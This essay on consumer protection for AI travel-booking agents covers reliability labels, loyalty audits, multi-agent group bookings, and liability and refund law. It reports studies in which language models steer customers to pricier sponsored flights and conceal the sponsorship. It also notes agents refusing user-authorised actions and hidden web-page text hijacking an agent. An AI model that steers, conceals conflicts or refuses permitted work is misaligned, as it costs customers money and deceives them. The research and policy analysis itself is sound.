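Existing guidance supports some of these entries. Consumer Reports' *Reliability and Operational Integrity*, part of a standard for AI in consumer finance, calls for consistent answers to similar requests from different users, warnings about outdated information, and a human fallback for any agent that acts for a consumer. British guidance on consumer law covers payments from suppliers.

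"99.9% reliable" and "99% reliable" look nearly the same on a website, although the second agent fails ten times as often. A count of wrong tickets makes the difference much clearer.

Such a label could also penalise honest companies. Suppose one company checks random bookings by hand and finds 9 of its 10 wrong tickets, while a competitor counts only complaints and finds 5 of its 15. The competitor's label would look better even though its agent made more mistakes. A fair comparison would need a common counting method and an outside check on the results. It is also not yet known how customers would respond. Rabanser and colleagues suggest research into whether measured reliability figures would match people's trust to an agent's actual reliability better than the agent's own statements of confidence do.

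### A reliable agent that serves someone else

The entry on who pays the company may be more useful to the customer than the failure rate. Suppose an agent always gets the dates, airports and price limits right, but always chooses a partner airline whose fares are $40 higher than those of an equally good flight. If the requirement covers only dates, airports and price limits, the agent's failure rate is zero, yet over 10,000 bookings a month it costs customers $400,000. Ten wrong tickets at $200 each would cost them $2,000.

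Language models often go along with such steering. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor.

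In a second experiment, the customer asked for a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Models that brought up a sponsored alternative often failed to mention the sponsorship, in 89% of cases for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Even the model that steered customers less in another test usually left out the sponsorship in this one. The company's instructions caused these failures, and the company could remove them by changing the instructions.

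Customers can partly protect themselves from sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. Asking for the table first cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open models and from 53% to zero among OpenAI's. This helps customers who chat with an assistant before buying, but does much less for those who let an agent buy unsupervised, unless the company has to show them the table before any purchase.

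Steering also works on people. In two experiments with 2,012 participants, reported in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Salvi and colleagues found that persuasion by a chatbot led many more people to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary placement in search results did. But when the researchers offered participants a choice between the book and a dollar, they found no significant sign that the persuaded group valued their books less. Paying more for the same flight would be a clearer loss, because the choice of an e-book is a matter of taste.

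The money at stake is growing. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). The paper also cites an experiment in which disclosing an advertisement lowered people's trust in the AI. Voluntary disclosure is therefore a weak safeguard, because a travel company that discloses its commissions may lose customers to one that doesn't.

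Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, has tried to define what a customer should get instead. *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* sets out its nine principles for financial products and contrasts them with banks' existing checks on whether a model is safe for the bank. A model can pass all of those checks and still extract as much money as possible from customers. Consumer Reports' *Duty of Loyalty* sets out the principle that a company should disclose conflicts of interest when they matter and accept no payment that would make its product favour a partner over an equally suitable alternative. Another principle, the "duty of vigor", goes further and requires a product to point out rights and options that would help the customer. For the booking agent, this could mean telling her that she can still cancel for free.

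The standard is voluntary, and Consumer Reports is still inviting companies to help test it. It covers finance, but the organisation has applied the same idea to travel. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes a booking agent that would resist hidden kickbacks. The paper draws on the law of agency, which requires a human agent to put the client's interests first. Software can't owe a legal duty, so that duty has to fall on the company that operates it.

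Testing an agent's loyalty can take fewer trials than testing for rare errors. A tester could give the agent the same 500 trips twice and change only which of two airlines pays commission. If the agent chooses the first airline 300 times when that airline pays and 200 times when its rival does, commission has shifted its choices by 20 percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points, so 500 trips are enough to detect a bias that affects a large share of bookings. *TourMart* (2026) proposes a tool for auditing this kind of steering by travel agents built on language models.

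Such tests are still immature. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tested an older, small model, GPT-4o mini, on 47 scenarios for an agent whose contract spells out its duties to the user. The AI grader passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios, and the failures included refusals to do things the user had authorised. The agent passed all three scenarios that checked for undisclosed payments from vendors, but three passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Less obvious mistakes in testing can also distort results. In an early version of Maier and colleagues' experiment, a limit on the length of the grader's output made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7%, when the earlier results implied about 65%.

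### When other people's agents are involved

An agent that is loyal to its user may still serve her badly when it deals with other people's agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with teams in which one agent served everyone. The comparison used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings with a shared resource: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, and group orders or bookings. Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings.

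The last setting is closest to the travel company's business. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people used agents to fill a shared food order or book a group trip, and one person in each group had a particular request, such as an early meal because of a medication schedule. The single agent met this request about twice as often as separate agents that could exchange messages.

Teams seldom failed because the request wasn't passed on. In at least 94% of the orders and bookings that teams completed, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but it had the message in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded with Claude Opus 5 and 62% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% without the rule. Separate agents don't have to do worse than a single agent. In the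 clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

The scenarios were designed to create conflicts, so they don't show how often real group bookings go wrong. A single agent serving eight friends also can't put each friend's interests first, a drawback these scores don't capture. For people who each bring their own agent, the checkout rule looks more practical. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a related loss, in which groups of nine agents left available capacity unused. Giving each agent in a group a different random number, instead of the same one, reduced the loss.

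### Getting the money back

The customer doesn't need to understand any of these tests if somebody reliably pays for the agent's mistakes. The best-known precedent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

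The ruling suggests that a company can't blame its software, but it doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation and waited about 15 months from the purchase for the decision. The chatbot only gave information that a person then acted on, whereas the booking agent spends the money itself.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has since stated the principle more broadly. Under its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance includes the example of a service that finds the cheapest deals, much like the booking agent. Such a service should clearly disclose how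 much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers.

In November, when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) confirmed that the same rules apply to agents that work for consumers. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the financial regulator also wants such agents to have clear limits. In the United States, existing federal laws against unfair and deceptive practices still apply to decisions by AI, according to Consumer Reports' *June 2026 Consumer Welfare AI Whitepaper* (2026).

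Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to enforce its rules by ordering refunds and imposing fines without first going to court, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that between April and October 2026 the CMA ordered more than £2.3 million in redress, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines, and opened new investigations into companies including Ryanair, Virgin Atlantic and Trainline. It has opened 20 investigations in total under these powers, so it can pursue a company that misleads thousands of customers, but not a single customer's dispute over a $600 ticket.

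Who bears the loss on that ticket depends on how the agent misused its authority:

- **The agent exceeds its limit.** If it pays $640 when the customer allowed $600, she has a strong claim.
- **The agent stays within its limit but chooses badly.** She authorised a payment of up to $600, so her bank may refuse to reverse it. Her claim is against the travel company, for a service that didn't match what it promised.
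- **Hidden text on a web page takes control of the agent.** She never wanted the purchase, but she did give the agent her card. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to her account and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. How this applies to software is unsettled.
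- **The customer makes the mistake.** If she types the wrong Tuesday, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, may let her cancel. The company's system must have given her no chance to correct the error, and she must report it promptly and not have used the ticket.

Contracts often shift losses back to the user. In April 2026 Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and found that all four use warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability to make users bear much of the risk of relying on the output. None expressly accepted a duty of loyalty or care. If the travel company owes its customer a refund for an error by the model, it may therefore be unable to recover the money from the model's supplier. The company can still promise its customers more than it gets from its supplier.

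Consumer Reports' *Consumer Agency and Control* describes what such a promise could include. The agent's authority would expire unless the customer renewed it, the customer could see and dispute each action, and the company would repay money lost through AI errors. At $200 per error, full repayment would cost an average of 20 cents per booking for an agent that gets one ticket in 1,000 wrong, and $2 for an agent that gets one in 100 wrong. An uncapped guarantee is therefore evidence that an agent is reliable, because it is more expensive to offer for an unreliable one. A customer could learn more from it than from a confidence score, provided that the company is solvent and pays claims readily.

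### Whether refunds are enough

Some people would conclude that liability does more for consumers than all the lifecycle frameworks together. None of those frameworks limits how many wrong tickets the booking agent may sell, whereas a refund compensates the customer whatever caused the error. Liability also gives the company a financial reason to prevent errors. Halving its ten monthly failures saves the company $100 if it pays $20 per wrong ticket, but $1,000 if it pays the full $200, which makes a better test or a second check of the date more likely to be worth the cost.

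These incentives weaken when customers don't claim. If only one in four asks for a refund, the company pays $500 a month instead of $2,000, and halving its failures saves it only $250. Many customers will never know that they have a claim. A customer who never saw the cheaper flight won't complain about paying $40 extra, and even one who found out might not spend an evening disputing it.

A refund can't undo other harms, such as a passport number sent to a stranger's server or a missed job interview. A company that faces one enormous loss may also go bankrupt before it pays.

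The case for liability is stronger when an agent books the wrong ticket, and an unlimited refund would probably help the customer more than any certificate the company could display. Limits on what the agent can do matter more for exposed passports and stranded travellers, because they work before the harm occurs. Even refunds depend partly on lifecycle work, because the customer may need a log of the request, the agent's version and the payment to prove that the mistake wasn't hers, and she doesn't hold that log.

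The company could spare customers much of the work of making a claim. The program that compares each ticket with the request could start a refund as soon as it finds a mismatch, before the customer notices. It wouldn't catch the $40 overcharge, because that ticket matches the request. Addressing that harm requires an outside tester or a regulator, who can add up 10,000 small losses that no single customer would pursue.
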